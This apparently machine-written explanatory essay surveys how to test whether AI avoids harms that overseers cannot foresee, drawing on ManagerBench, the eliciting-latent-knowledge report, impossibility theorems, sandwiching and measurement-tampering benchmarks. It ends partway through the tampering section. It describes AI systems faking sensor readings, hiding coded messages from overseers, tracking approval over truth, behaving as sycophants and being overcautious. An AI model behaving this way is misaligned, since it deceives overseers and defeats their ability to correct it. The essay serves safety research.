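# Evaluating whether AI avoids harms that only superhuman prediction could foresee

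## Why human labels cannot settle the question

Before developers let an AI system advise people or act for them, they usually test whether it avoids causing harm. People write test situations and decide which response to each would be harmful, and the system's score is the share of situations in which it avoids that response. The person, group or system that judges the responses is the overseer, and the recorded judgement ("harmful" or "safe") is the label.

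Human labeling works only if the overseer can tell which action is harmful. Overseers usually can, but a model that predicts the world better than people do may predict harm from an action that looks fine to everyone who checks it. The foresight gap is the set of consequences that a model can predict but its overseers cannot. When an action's harm falls in this gap, people can label the action correctly only by luck. The size of the gap today depends on how well AI systems forecast, which researchers can measure separately, but the labeling problem is the same whatever the gap's size.

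### The ordinary test

*ManagerBench* (2025), a benchmark by Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, uses human ratings of harm to select its test scenarios. Three language models wrote scenarios in which an AI manager must choose between an option that meets a goal, such as raising a farm's crop yield, but hurts people, and one that spares them but misses the goal. Twenty-five annotators rated examples on a seven-point scale, answering "Which option is more harmful to humans?" Simhi and colleagues moved scenarios out of the main test if the average rating for their domain or category of harm was too close to neutral, which left 1,428. A model's "Harm Avoidance" score is the percentage of these in which it picks the harmless option. In runs from August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 44% and the small open model Qwen-3-8B 7%.

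The filter is sensible, since a test needs an answer key that people agree on, but it also removes the cases at issue here. If no annotator can see a harm, the annotators rate the scenario neutral and the filter drops it. Worse, if one option carries a small visible harm and the other a large invisible one, the answer key names the wrong option, and a model that avoids the larger harm loses marks.

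Using an AI judge to score responses does not help much. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of agents that fetch web pages, GPT-4o rates each response for harm from 1 to 5. The study validates these ratings by comparing 400 of the judge's harmful-or-not verdicts with those of a human annotator, so the human verdict is still the standard. The two agree on 86% of them.

In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled 100 prompts that look innocent but could lead to bad outcomes if somebody acts on the answer. A language model proposed long-term consequences for each prompt. Annotators checked whether the chain of reasoning ended in a harm that common sense would recognise, then set the final label themselves. The model's proposals help annotators consider more consequences, but they would still reject a correct prediction that seemed far-fetched to them.

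*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Some tasks in this field have no clear criteria, and people systematically misjudge them, so a reviewer's approval does not show that the work is correct. When AI systems are trained on that approval, the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. According to the paper, researchers can currently test their methods reliably only on models weaker than people. The paper is about research output, not harmful actions, but its argument applies to both, because an overseer's mistaken approval produces a label that looks like any other.

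### Two water treatments

Suppose a town asks an AI agent to choose between two treatments for its drinking water, A and B. The town's engineers have studied both and rate them equally safe. The agent correctly predicts that 8% of residents will develop a serious illness within twelve years under treatment A, and 0.1% under treatment B. The engineers' label, "equally safe", is therefore false, and a tester cannot use it to score the agent's choice.

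To call A harmful when nobody has noticed anything wrong with it, one needs a definition of harm that does not depend on noticing. The counterfactual comparative account, the dominant one in philosophy, supplies it. In the standard wording that Carlson (2018) gives, an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula, with a chosen default action as the alternative:

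harm = max{0, U(alternative) − U(actual)}

Here U(actual) is how well off the person is after the action, and U(alternative) is how well off she would have been under the default. Taking the maximum with zero stops one person's gain from cancelling another's loss. Before acting, an agent cannot know either quantity, so it calculates the expected harm, which is the average harm over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

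A medical example from the same paper shows what the formula adds to ordinary statistics. A disease kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A second drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Both drugs have an 80% survival rate, but the first harms nobody, while the second kills some patients who would have lived without it, amounting to 10% of all patients. Even a complete record of outcomes cannot reveal this difference, because identifying harm requires a causal model of what would have happened to the same patients untreated.

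In the water example, if B is the default and each serious illness counts as a loss of one unit, the expected harm of A is the share of residents who fall ill under A but would have stayed well under B. At most 0.1% would have fallen ill either way, so that share is between 7.9% and 8%.

Philosophers dispute the account. One familiar difficulty is pre-emption. If the town would otherwise have picked some third treatment just as bad, the account implies that A is harmless. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead uses a contrastive definition, in which an event harms someone if it, rather than a contrast event, causes a state in which she is worse off than in a contrast state. Carlson tentatively argues that a contrastive version of the comparative account does not help much. Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, goes further in *The real problem with counterfactual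 accounts of harm* (2026), arguing that in most standard cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been.

That last objection applies to the water example, since there may be no fact about whether a particular resident would have stayed well under B. But a test of the agent needs only that A leads to far more illness than B, and comparing the two rates shows this without identifying any victims. "Worse off than under the alternative action", comparing expected outcomes, is an adequate working definition.

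### Three grades of unforeseeable harm

Unforeseen harms differ in what people would need in order to recognise them later. Some become plain once they happen. *Out of Plumb* (Renner, 2009) recounts how Washington, DC, changed its water disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine, which released lead into the water residents drank from 2001 to 2004. More than 4,000 of the homes tested had lead above 15 parts per billion, the level at which US rules require utilities to act. This is clearly bad, but people were still slow to recognise it. The utility left out five samples with high lead, which kept it within the legal limit. Early studies also found no link between the tap water and high lead levels in children's blood, though a 2009 analysis found one.

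A larger case comes from Bangladesh, where millions of shallow wells gave people an alternative to infected surface water beginning in the early 1970s, as Mead (2004) describes in *Risky Trade-offs*. Infections fell, but arsenic in the groundwater then caused skin disease and cancers. Many households have since switched to neighbours' low-arsenic wells, but *Deep Tubewell Use and Child Diarrhea in Rural Bangladesh* notes that water from shallow low-arsenic wells may carry more human faeces.

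Other harms go unrecognized even after they happen, until someone explains the mechanism. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is about getting a model to tell what it believes about facts its overseers cannot check. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. The system could corrupt the electronics by exploiting physics that no human knows, so that people would still see a diamond on the screen after it was gone. If someone showed them how the trick worked, they would agree at once that the diamond was gone. In the water example, the equivalent is an illness that doctors attribute to age or diet until someone traces it to the treatment.

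There may also be harms that people never recognise. Christiano and colleagues describe a viewer who sees a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant manipulator chose for its long-run effect. Five years later the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips, and finds no fault in the reasoning when they review it. In another case, which involves no manipulator, a slight change in the air makes people lose their good sense so slowly that an observer cannot tell anything has gone wrong.

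These differences determine whether a tester can ever get a label. Waiting and measuring will produce one for lead or arsenic, and a good explanation may produce one for the corrupted camera. No later judgement of the advertisement can be trusted, because the advertisement changed the judge's standards.

The advertisement also involves a different kind of mistake from the engineers'. Expected harm depends on how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be for the people affected, and overseers can misjudge either. The engineers would call the illness terrible but do not know it is coming. Someone who foresaw the viewer's whole change of heart and saw nothing bad in it would predict correctly but arguably misjudge the value. Evidence can settle what will happen, but people may still disagree about whether it is bad. If a model keeps avoiding an action for reasons that well-informed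 people reject, those reasons may reflect something these people have missed, or the model may have bad values. The water example avoids this second problem because everyone in it agrees that the illness is bad.

### Predicting, reporting and acting

To protect the town, an agent must predict the illness, report it when asked, and choose treatment B. It can fail at any one of these while succeeding at the others.

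Simhi and colleagues found a wide gap between how models rated harm and how they acted. They asked the models the same question about harm that they had asked the human annotators. On a scale where 1 means that the goal-serving option is much more harmful, people gave an average of 2.14 and Qwen-3-8B gave 1.07. The model thus rated the harm as more severe than people did, yet it chose the harmless option in only 7% of scenarios. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 56% harmless choices to under 1% when it was instructed that nothing matters except the goal, although the predicted consequences were unchanged.

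A model's answer can differ from its prediction. It might predict the illness correctly and still answer "both are safe" because that is what the engineers would say. Its choice might then follow either the prediction or the answer, and a tester who reads only the answer cannot tell which.

Evaluators also need to interpret a model's actions carefully. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) split the rate of harmful actions into how often the model reaches a decision and how often that decision is harmful. A 5% rate can come from a model that always decides and refuses harm 95% of the time, or from one that decides in a tenth of its runs and does harm in half of those. In their simulated work environments, the low rates of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, so they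 are weak evidence that the model is safe. The model's one-word choice between harm and refusal almost perfectly predicted the software command it then issued, so its stated choices matched its actions in that setting. They studied only this model.

### Three rival hypotheses and how to weigh them

An agent that picks treatment B could be any of three kinds of model. A harm-averse model avoids A because it predicts the illness, whether or not an overseer could foresee it. (Richens and colleagues call an agent "harm averse" if it risks harm only for a comparatively greater benefit. Here the term describes what the model responds to, not how much benefit it requires before risking harm.) An approval-tracking model avoids only what its overseer would judge harmful. The engineers see no difference between A and B, so this model would have picked B by chance. A surface-matching model avoids actions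 that resemble the harms described in its training text. Neither treatment resembles a poisoning, so this model would also have picked B by chance.

A high score on an ordinary test is consistent with all three. *ManagerBench* checks for surface-matching with a control set of 1,012 scenarios in which the option that serves the goal damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. The sensible choice is to accept the damage. Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 96% for avoiding harm to people, accepted it 13% of the time. This looks at least partly like a reaction to the appearance of harm, though overcaution could also produce it. The control works because people know that furniture does not suffer. But it cannot separate a harm-averse model from an approval-tracking one, because people can see the right answer in every scenario.

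The likelihood ratio measures how well a test separates two hypotheses. It is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the odds after the test, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose that a harm-averse model picks the safer treatment 90% of the time, allowing for some noise, and an approval-tracking model picks it 50% of the time. One correct choice then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in favour of harm-aversion, and ten correct choices in ten independent cases give 1.8 to the tenth power, or about 357. A sceptic who started at 100 to 1 against harm-aversion would end at roughly 3.6 to 1 in favour. A wrong choice has a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so nine correct choices out of ten give about 40, and seven give about 0.5, which slightly favours approval-tracking.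 A surface-matching model also picks at random here, so the same ratios apply to it and the test cannot distinguish it from an approval-tracking model.

That calculation depends heavily on the ten choices being independent. Bowkis and colleagues warn that ten research papers that share one assumption are worth far less than ten separate pieces of evidence. Likewise, if all ten pairs of treatments depend on the same piece of chemistry, the ten choices may count for little more than one, and the ratio stays close to 1.8.

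The larger obstacle is that the engineers have to mark the choices without knowing which treatment is worse. If they set the answer key by coin toss, the harm-averse model matches it half the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5). The approval-tracking model also matches it half the time, so the ratio of their match rates drops to 1.

If the engineers can instead foresee the illness, they can mark every choice correctly, but the approval-tracking model then follows their judgement and avoids A as reliably as the harm-averse model does. The ratio is again 1 (0.9/0.9), and adding more cases of this kind doesn't change it. The main *ManagerBench* scenarios are all of this kind, since Simhi and colleagues kept only the domains and types of harm that people could see.

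## What theory says about inferring hidden cases from visible ones

Developers might still hope that a model trained to avoid the harms people can see will also avoid the ones they can't. That depends on generalisation, which is how a model behaves in cases unlike those it was trained on. Theorists have studied this most closely for a related problem, which is whether a model that learns to answer checkable questions truthfully will also be truthful about things nobody can check.

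### The SmartVault

The guarded diamond in the previous section comes from the SmartVault, a thought experiment by Christiano and colleagues. An AI system operates a building full of sensors and actuators. A model called the predictor takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record next. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate the ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would rate well. A plan that removes the diamond but leaves a convincing picture of it on the screen rates as well as a plan that protects the diamond.

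The predictor can predict that video correctly only if it somehow represents the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People cannot grade the reporter's answers about sophisticated plans, so they train it on simple plans, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when the plans become too complicated for them to follow.

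To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human observer each have a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor's has a variable for what occupies each point in space. A direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports its location in human terms. A human simulator instead uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

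Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. If the people labelling the data ever make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and gets a lower loss than the other reporter.

Harder training cases do not separate a reporter that reports what the predictor knows from one that imitates a human observer. A person could run the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong. But one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could invent would get them all right, and it would still miss a trick that relies on unknown physics. AI assistants could teach people new science, which would let them label more cases, but the reporter could then imitate the best-taught observer.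 Christiano and colleagues see no reason why teaching people should keep pace with gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, so there may always be something that the predictor has learned and the best-taught observer has not.

### From answers to choices

The same argument applies to an agent that chooses actions instead of answering questions. The previous section showed that tests on visible harms cannot distinguish a harm-averse agent from an approval-tracking one. Training on visible harms doesn't favor either agent, because as long as the overseers' labels are right, "avoid what I predict will do harm" and "avoid what the overseers would condemn" always pick the same option and earn the same reward. The first rule corresponds to the direct translator and the second to the human simulator. If the visible harms also all look alike, a surface-matching agent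 earns that reward too.

The parallel is not exact, because a reporter only has to translate what the predictor has computed, while an agent must also give the harm some weight when choosing an action. Proof that an AI reports honestly would therefore not settle whether it acts to avoid the harms it predicts.

Choices also carry less information than answers. An approval-tracking agent that sees no difference between A and B still picks B half the time, but a human simulator asked to describe the town's health in twelve years is unlikely to guess the right illness. And a choice may reflect a trade-off, whereas an answer is either true or false. If B cost ten times as much as A, an agent that chose A might have foreseen the illness and judged B too expensive.

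### The 2026 impossibility theorems

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the SmartVault argument mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect facts about the world, an agent's decisions and a utility (the score that training rewards). An arrow from a fact to a decision means the agent sees that fact before deciding. Such facts are observable for that agent, and all others are latent.

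The same fact can be latent for one party and observable for another. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from the orbit of Uranus, but observable for Johann Galle once he pointed a telescope at it in 1846. A fact can also be latent for both parties even when one of them can infer it far better. A drone and its operator may receive the same laser-scanner readings, but only the drone can turn them into shapes and distances. In the water example, if the agent and the engineers read the same chemistry reports, the future illness is latent for both, but the agent has the better model for inferring it. The engineers cannot reward the agent for being right about the illness, because their feedback can depend only on what they observe.

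Friedl and colleagues then separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer D = y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if y is the value that the agent itself considers most likely:

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ

Here o is what the agent observes, and Pr_A is probability according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken flag is honest but not truthful.

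This definition covers best guesses but not degrees of confidence, which matter for harm. If the engineers ask whether one particular resident will fall ill under treatment A, an honest agent has to answer no, because the chance is only 8%. They would need to ask whether more residents across the whole town will fall ill under A than under B. Let Y be the answer.

**Theorem 4.1** gives an encouraging result for cases where the agent's observations settle the value of Y, meaning that anyone with a perfect model of the world would be certain of it. Above some level of capability, the agent's best guess in these cases is always right, and honest answers are the same as truthful ones. The proof measures capability by regret, δ, which is the expected utility the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that if an agent has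 low regret across all variations of its environment, the probabilities in its world model are off by at most an amount proportional to δ. The agent therefore gives the true value y* a probability of at least 1 − Cδ, for some constant C. When Cδ is below one half, y* is more probable than any other value, so it is the agent's best guess.

In the town, this means a sufficiently capable agent believes A is worse if the chemistry reports contain enough to work out the illness. Rewarding true answers would then reward honest ones. But the engineers can't observe the truth directly, so they reward agreement with their own best guess, E. The agent scores 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise.

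**Theorem 5.1** concerns overseers who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, in some training situation, the agent's observations point to one value for the overseer's guess and another for the truth:

argmax Pr(E = y | o) ≠ argmax Pr(Y = y | o)

Every agent that does as well as possible in training then answers with E while believing something else. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a broader name for the human simulator, since the overseer might be a machine. If the engineers always overlook by-products that take years to act, and some of the training pairs contain one, an agent that maximises its reward learns to expect this error and endorses whatever the engineers would endorse. Random errors do less damage because, if the agent cannot predict them, the truth may still be its best guess about what the engineers will say.

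The "every" in this theorem holds only if the agents are optimal, and real agents are not. Christiano and colleagues expected that training could tolerate some errors in practice. If it needs only 10,000 examples to produce an honest reporter, it can work with an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They also suggest penalising only the answers that a person is confident are wrong, so that arbitrary labels do not reward imitation.

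Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the overseer makes no mistakes in training. Friedl and colleagues illustrate it with a model that learns to say whether code is correct. A human engineer labels every training snippet correctly. Developers then show the model adversarial code, with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. One model may have learned to predict whether code is correct, and another whether the engineer would call it correct. Both match every training label, but they disagree about the adversarial code.

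Let S be the set of training situations. Let the utility U equal 1 when D = y*, the true answer, and let Ũ equal 1 when D = E. If the overseer is right throughout S, then U and Ũ have the same optimal policies in every situation in S. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. In a situation σ outside S where the overseer is wrong, the best policy under Ũ gives the wrong answer and scores 0 under U. An agent that pursues Ũ everywhere therefore behaves optimally in training but answers dishonestly at σ. Training may produce this agent if the training strategy doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another.

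In the town example, suppose the engineers train the agent only on pairs of treatments with decades of health records. All their labels are correct, and the agent matches every one. The choice between A and B lies outside that set, because the engineers are wrong about it. The agent may pick B because it predicts the illness, or it may treat the two as equal because the engineers would. Testing the agent on well-studied pairs held back from training would not show which it will do, since both kinds of agent would pass.

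### How much the theorems establish

The short proof of Theorem 5.2 relies almost entirely on the indifference assumption. If training may output any agent that does perfectly on S, and some dishonest agent does perfectly on S, then training may output a dishonest agent. The formal definition of indifference includes the phrase "for all the developers know", so the theorem limits what developers can guarantee when they don't know which agent their algorithm favours. Friedl and colleagues state a broader conclusion in their abstract, that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. But the theorem does not cover a training algorithm known to favour honest solutions.

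The theorem also doesn't establish how often the bad outcome occurs, which might be in nearly every training run or in one in a million. A developer who has other reasons to think that harm-averse models are four times as likely as approval-tracking ones can keep that estimate, but more labelled tests will not improve the odds.

Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also require that the decision not affect anything else the utility depends on, which matters when moving from answers to actions. An answer scored against a label meets this condition. So does a choice of water treatment, if the engineers only compare it with the choice they would have made. The condition would fail if the reward depended on how the water affected people. Theorem 5.2 does not need this condition, so it extends to harm avoidance more easily than the other two.

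Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that when a model can react to signs of being tested, a finite set of behavioural tests can only narrow it down to a class of models that behave alike under test.

Friedl and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour may not reveal its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that behaviour may not reveal the agent's beliefs either, even when the goal is held fixed. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect its usual patients. Doctors want to use it for people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit all the data so far. In one, the new patients do well 80% of the time on the first treatment and 20% on the second. In the other, the figures are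 40% and 80%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will recommend for these patients.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers cannot infer from behaviour alone how harmful an AI believes its decisions to be. Observers can sometimes set bounds tight enough to rule a decision out, especially if the new condition was already common in the data. But calculating the bounds requires records of how earlier decisions turned out, which the town will not have for twelve years. These limits do not apply to evidence from inside the model, such as probes.

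### Whether training favours the honest solution

Taken literally, the indifference assumption is probably false, because training algorithms have inductive biases, which favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) sets out the optimistic case. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, and a language model already has concepts related to human values from its training text. The intended behaviour may then be the simplest fit to the feedback, and training may settle on it even when some labels are wrong. Experiments in which strong models outperform the weaker models that supervised them give this some support.

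Harris and colleagues do not expect inference from visible cases to hidden ones to work for systematic errors. When raters reward agreement, models learn to tell people they are right, because that rule is simple and earns high reward. "Avoid what the overseers would condemn" is arguably a simple rule too.

In one of Harris and colleagues' small experiments, a model judges whether a user's one-digit sum is correct, and the reward for agreeing with wrong sums depends on how suggestible the overseer is. After ordinary training, the model accepted 48% of wrong sums, about the same as before. They then trained it with prompts that stated the overseer's suggestibility, and at test time described an overseer stricter than any in training. The rate fell to 22% on average. Six of nine runs learned to follow the description and three stayed sycophantic, though only the random seed differed between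 runs.

Chance can therefore decide which rule a model learns. However, this example doesn't fit Theorem 5.2 exactly, because part of the training rewarded accuracy more than agreement, so the three failed runs presumably scored worse in training too. The overseers in training also varied along a scale that the model could extend. There is no obvious similar scale from what the town's engineers know to an illness that nobody has foreseen.

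Christiano and colleagues had already looked for biases that would favour the direct translator. A bias towards simplicity seems to do so only while the predictor is small. A direct translator needs just a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts, while a human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, so past some size it is more complex than the model of human reasoning, which doesn't grow. The human simulator may also need to add very little, since a predictor that has learned about people already contains a model of their reasoning.

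Christiano and colleagues found a penalty on computing time more promising. The predictor has already computed what happened, so a direct translator can look up the result, while a human simulator has to reason from the video afresh. The penalty favours honesty only if the training problems make that reasoning take enough computing time. They could not rule out a dataset of such problems and left the question for further research.

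The Alignment Research Center, which published the ELK report, then invited outsiders to propose solutions. Its *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals, 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all. A proposal won a prize if it appeared to survive every counterexample on the Center's list. The Center responded to the main families of proposals with new counterexamples.

In one winning idea, a thief slides a fake picture in front of the camera, faster on each attempt. Once the swap fits between two video frames, the human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing has changed in the room. Training could penalise such jumps. Similarly, the engineers could lower the dose of a known by-product below what their instruments can detect and check whether the agent's caution fades gradually or stops abruptly. The Center objects that a small change in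 the room may be a large change inside the predictor. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding "not" reverses the meaning, so honest answers would jump too.

Another group of proposals rewards a reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task, on the theory that true information is useful. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that hides coded information in its answers to questions nobody can check. The second AI can use that information, so the reporter can earn the reward even if its answers are false.

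The Center wants a method that works in the worst case, so these counterexamples only have to be possible. Some of the proposals they rule out might still work on real models. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, explain why training data alone cannot determine the hidden cases. Suppose a function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same range leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Many functions fit these three points. The natural guess, the function that leaves every number unchanged, maps 0 to 0, while the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 maps 0 to 9. Among all the functions that fit, each of the 19 possible values at 0 is equally common. Choosing the natural guess because it is simpler does not help much, since simplicity depends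 on the language of description, and a suitable language can give any function a short description.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity relative to what a learner already knows. A language model's knowledge includes everything it absorbed from its training text, which is full of statements that illness is bad and equally full of people judging each other's conduct. Both rules are therefore simple by this measure, and it is hard to tell from first principles which is simpler. Confidence in the harm-averse model has to rest instead on evidence about how networks generalise in practice. The difficulty is no reason to treat the two rules as equally likely, because the same argument would cast doubt on whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

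Developers can also make some use of the uncertainty. If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrust any plan if even one reporter mentioned tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm no human would have raised is probably not simulating a human. The town could likewise train several agents and investigate any choice they disagree on, but this fails if they have all learned to track approval.

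### When the model's concepts differ from ours

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the word "illness" in a question refers to something in the agent's own model. Christiano and colleagues call the failure of this assumption ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world. An AI might reason about atoms where people reason about solid objects, or forecast social change from patterns that never refer to individual people. They worry most about a messy mismatch that fits neither description, and note that much of the computation inside existing language models is already hard to recognise. In 2021 they could not say whether this problem made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

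Suppose the town's agent makes its predictions from thousands of chemical and cellular quantities, none of which means "ill". To avoid illness, it must have learned some combination of them that represents illness. Training on familiar poisons might produce a combination that matches illness in all of those cases but misses the slow damage done by treatment A. The agent would then predict everything that happens in the residents' bodies but not count that damage as harm. It would fail on the same case as an agent that tracks the engineers' approval, though for a different reason.

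Dropping the shared-variables assumption therefore makes the developers' position worse. The agent can still act as a human simulator, because any agent that predicts what the overseers will say must represent their answers in some form. Answering honestly becomes harder to learn, and even to define. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world.

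### Narrow questions and later judgement

Some harms may involve concepts that nobody has yet. Christiano and colleagues argue in an appendix that developers may not need answers about those. Their "narrow elicitation" covers only questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened. Most of these questions are about why things look normal. If a camera shows healthy people going about their lives, an honest AI should be able to distinguish this from actors, a recording, or people whose neurons are controlled by tiny machines.

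They think there is a good chance this is enough, because if AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to grow wiser, people can settle the hard questions later. Christiano and colleagues sketch how an AI could act on that later judgement now. A person looks over the futures the AI is considering and asks narrow questions about the next 24 hours, such as whether she gets enough to eat. She picks the future self she would most trust to decide. That self picks a successor in the same way, and so on through a long chain, until the last person judges the AI's options. The AI predicts these choices, so nobody has to wait for them. It doesn't need to predict the final verdict in detail, because keeping people safe and their options open should serve almost any verdict.

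The water example suits this approach because everybody understands illness, and the engineers need only an honest answer to whether more residents will fall ill under A. But the approach assumes that the reporter is honest, which Theorem 5.2 leaves without a guarantee.

Honest answers to narrow questions do not expose harms that people would never recognise. The AI may describe as chance anything that people cannot model, so a clever plan that works by an unknown mechanism sounds the same as random noise. For the advertisement that turns its viewer into a maker of paperclips, Christiano and colleagues instead compare possible futures. The viewer could have seen many different advertisements and had no reason to prefer one. In almost all of the resulting futures, the viewer's later self thinks that devoting a life to paperclips would be a mistake. The single later self who disagrees is suspect,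 even if nobody can find a flaw in its reasoning.

This comparison fails for the slow change in the air. If most possible atmospheres would impair people's judgement, the sane future is the exception and the majority verdict comes from impaired people. Christiano and colleagues respond by favouring, by default, the conditions to which humans are adapted. They see the danger more as a general hazard of rapid technological change than as an alignment problem. Somebody still has to decide which new conditions are similar enough to the old ones, and that also requires foresight.

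The comparison would also miss a harm that every option shares. If all the advertisements slowly affected their viewers in the same way, no future would stand out. The AI would also have to answer questions about what would have happened if other people or AI systems had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues think this may require something beyond ELK, and they leave open whether an AI could do it.

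## Experiments with deliberately weakened overseers

Theory doesn't settle how real networks behave when their overseers are wrong, but experimenters can test this by creating a foresight gap on purpose. They choose questions whose answers they know and use a person or model that knows less as the overseer. They train the model under study on the overseer's labels, or let the overseer judge its work, and then score the result against the correct answers they withheld.

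Suppose the town's engineers already know that a by-product of treatment A causes illness. They recruit trainees who have never heard of it, have them label the training cases, and see whether the agent still avoids A. An agent that tracks the trainees' approval picks between A and B at random, while a harm-averse agent picks B, and the engineers know enough to grade the choice. Each correct choice now has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, compared with 1 when nobody knew the answer. However, the test only shows how the agent handles gaps in the trainees' knowledge, and the engineers need to know how it handles gaps in their own.

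### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report, proposed a version of this for people and language models in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra's example was health advice from OpenAI's GPT-3. The model had absorbed far more about illness than the average person on Reddit, but by default it continued a text as a random internet user might, so it gave worse advice than it could have. Cotra looked for tasks like this, with no simple automatic score. Go is not such a task, because although the program AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, the result of each game is enough to train it.

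The name "sandwiching" refers to the model's position between non-experts, who are less capable than the model and have to train or question it, and experts, who are more capable and score the outcome. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts, and any data from them, should be kept out of training. Another commenter pointed out that people mostly agree on what good medical advice is, so success there would not carry over to questions where the standards are in dispute. Sandwiching on medical advice therefore addresses the engineers' mistake, which is a failure to predict, but not the mistake of someone who foresees an outcome and misjudges its value.

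*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a first small test. Participants were given 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional exam questions, and a chat assistant that often got such questions wrong. They averaged 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the assistant, whose own best score was 65.6%. The published estimate for experts is 90%. In a second task, people had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story. They scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the assistant, which scored 66.9% by itself.

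People outperformed an assistant that knew more than they did, partly by cross-examining it. They asked a separate true-or-false question about each option and reset the conversation in between, so that the assistant could not simply stay consistent with its earlier answer. They also learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

The test was easier than real oversight in one respect, because Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after each question. The feedback doesn't seem to have mattered much, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. They also dropped one participant from each group of five for doing too well alone. The design requires this, but it makes it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help.

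The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. Their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but was right on only 81% of those. Some participants accepted false claims from the assistant because the claims sounded plausible. Engineers who were 99% sure that a treatment was safe would probably stop looking for harms.

Sandwiching of this kind measures how well people can extract what a model knows. A town that used it would learn whether its engineers could discover the by-product with the agent's help, but not whether the agent would avoid the by-product if nobody asked.

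### Tampered measurements

Weak instruments can also make an overseer weak. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied cases where an AI system manipulates several measurements at once so that a bad outcome looks good. They built four text datasets, one of which turns the SmartVault into computer code. The vault is a Python list that starts with a diamond in it, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run commands that may change it. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed contents. In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has rewritten the vault so that it always reports full shine and prints "Diamond". As a result, all three measurements pass even though the diamond is gone.

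The training data contain 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted examples, every measurement passes although the diamond is missing. The detection methods are given the measurements but not the truth, and must score real successes higher than fakes. Roger and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a random real success scores higher than a random fake, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

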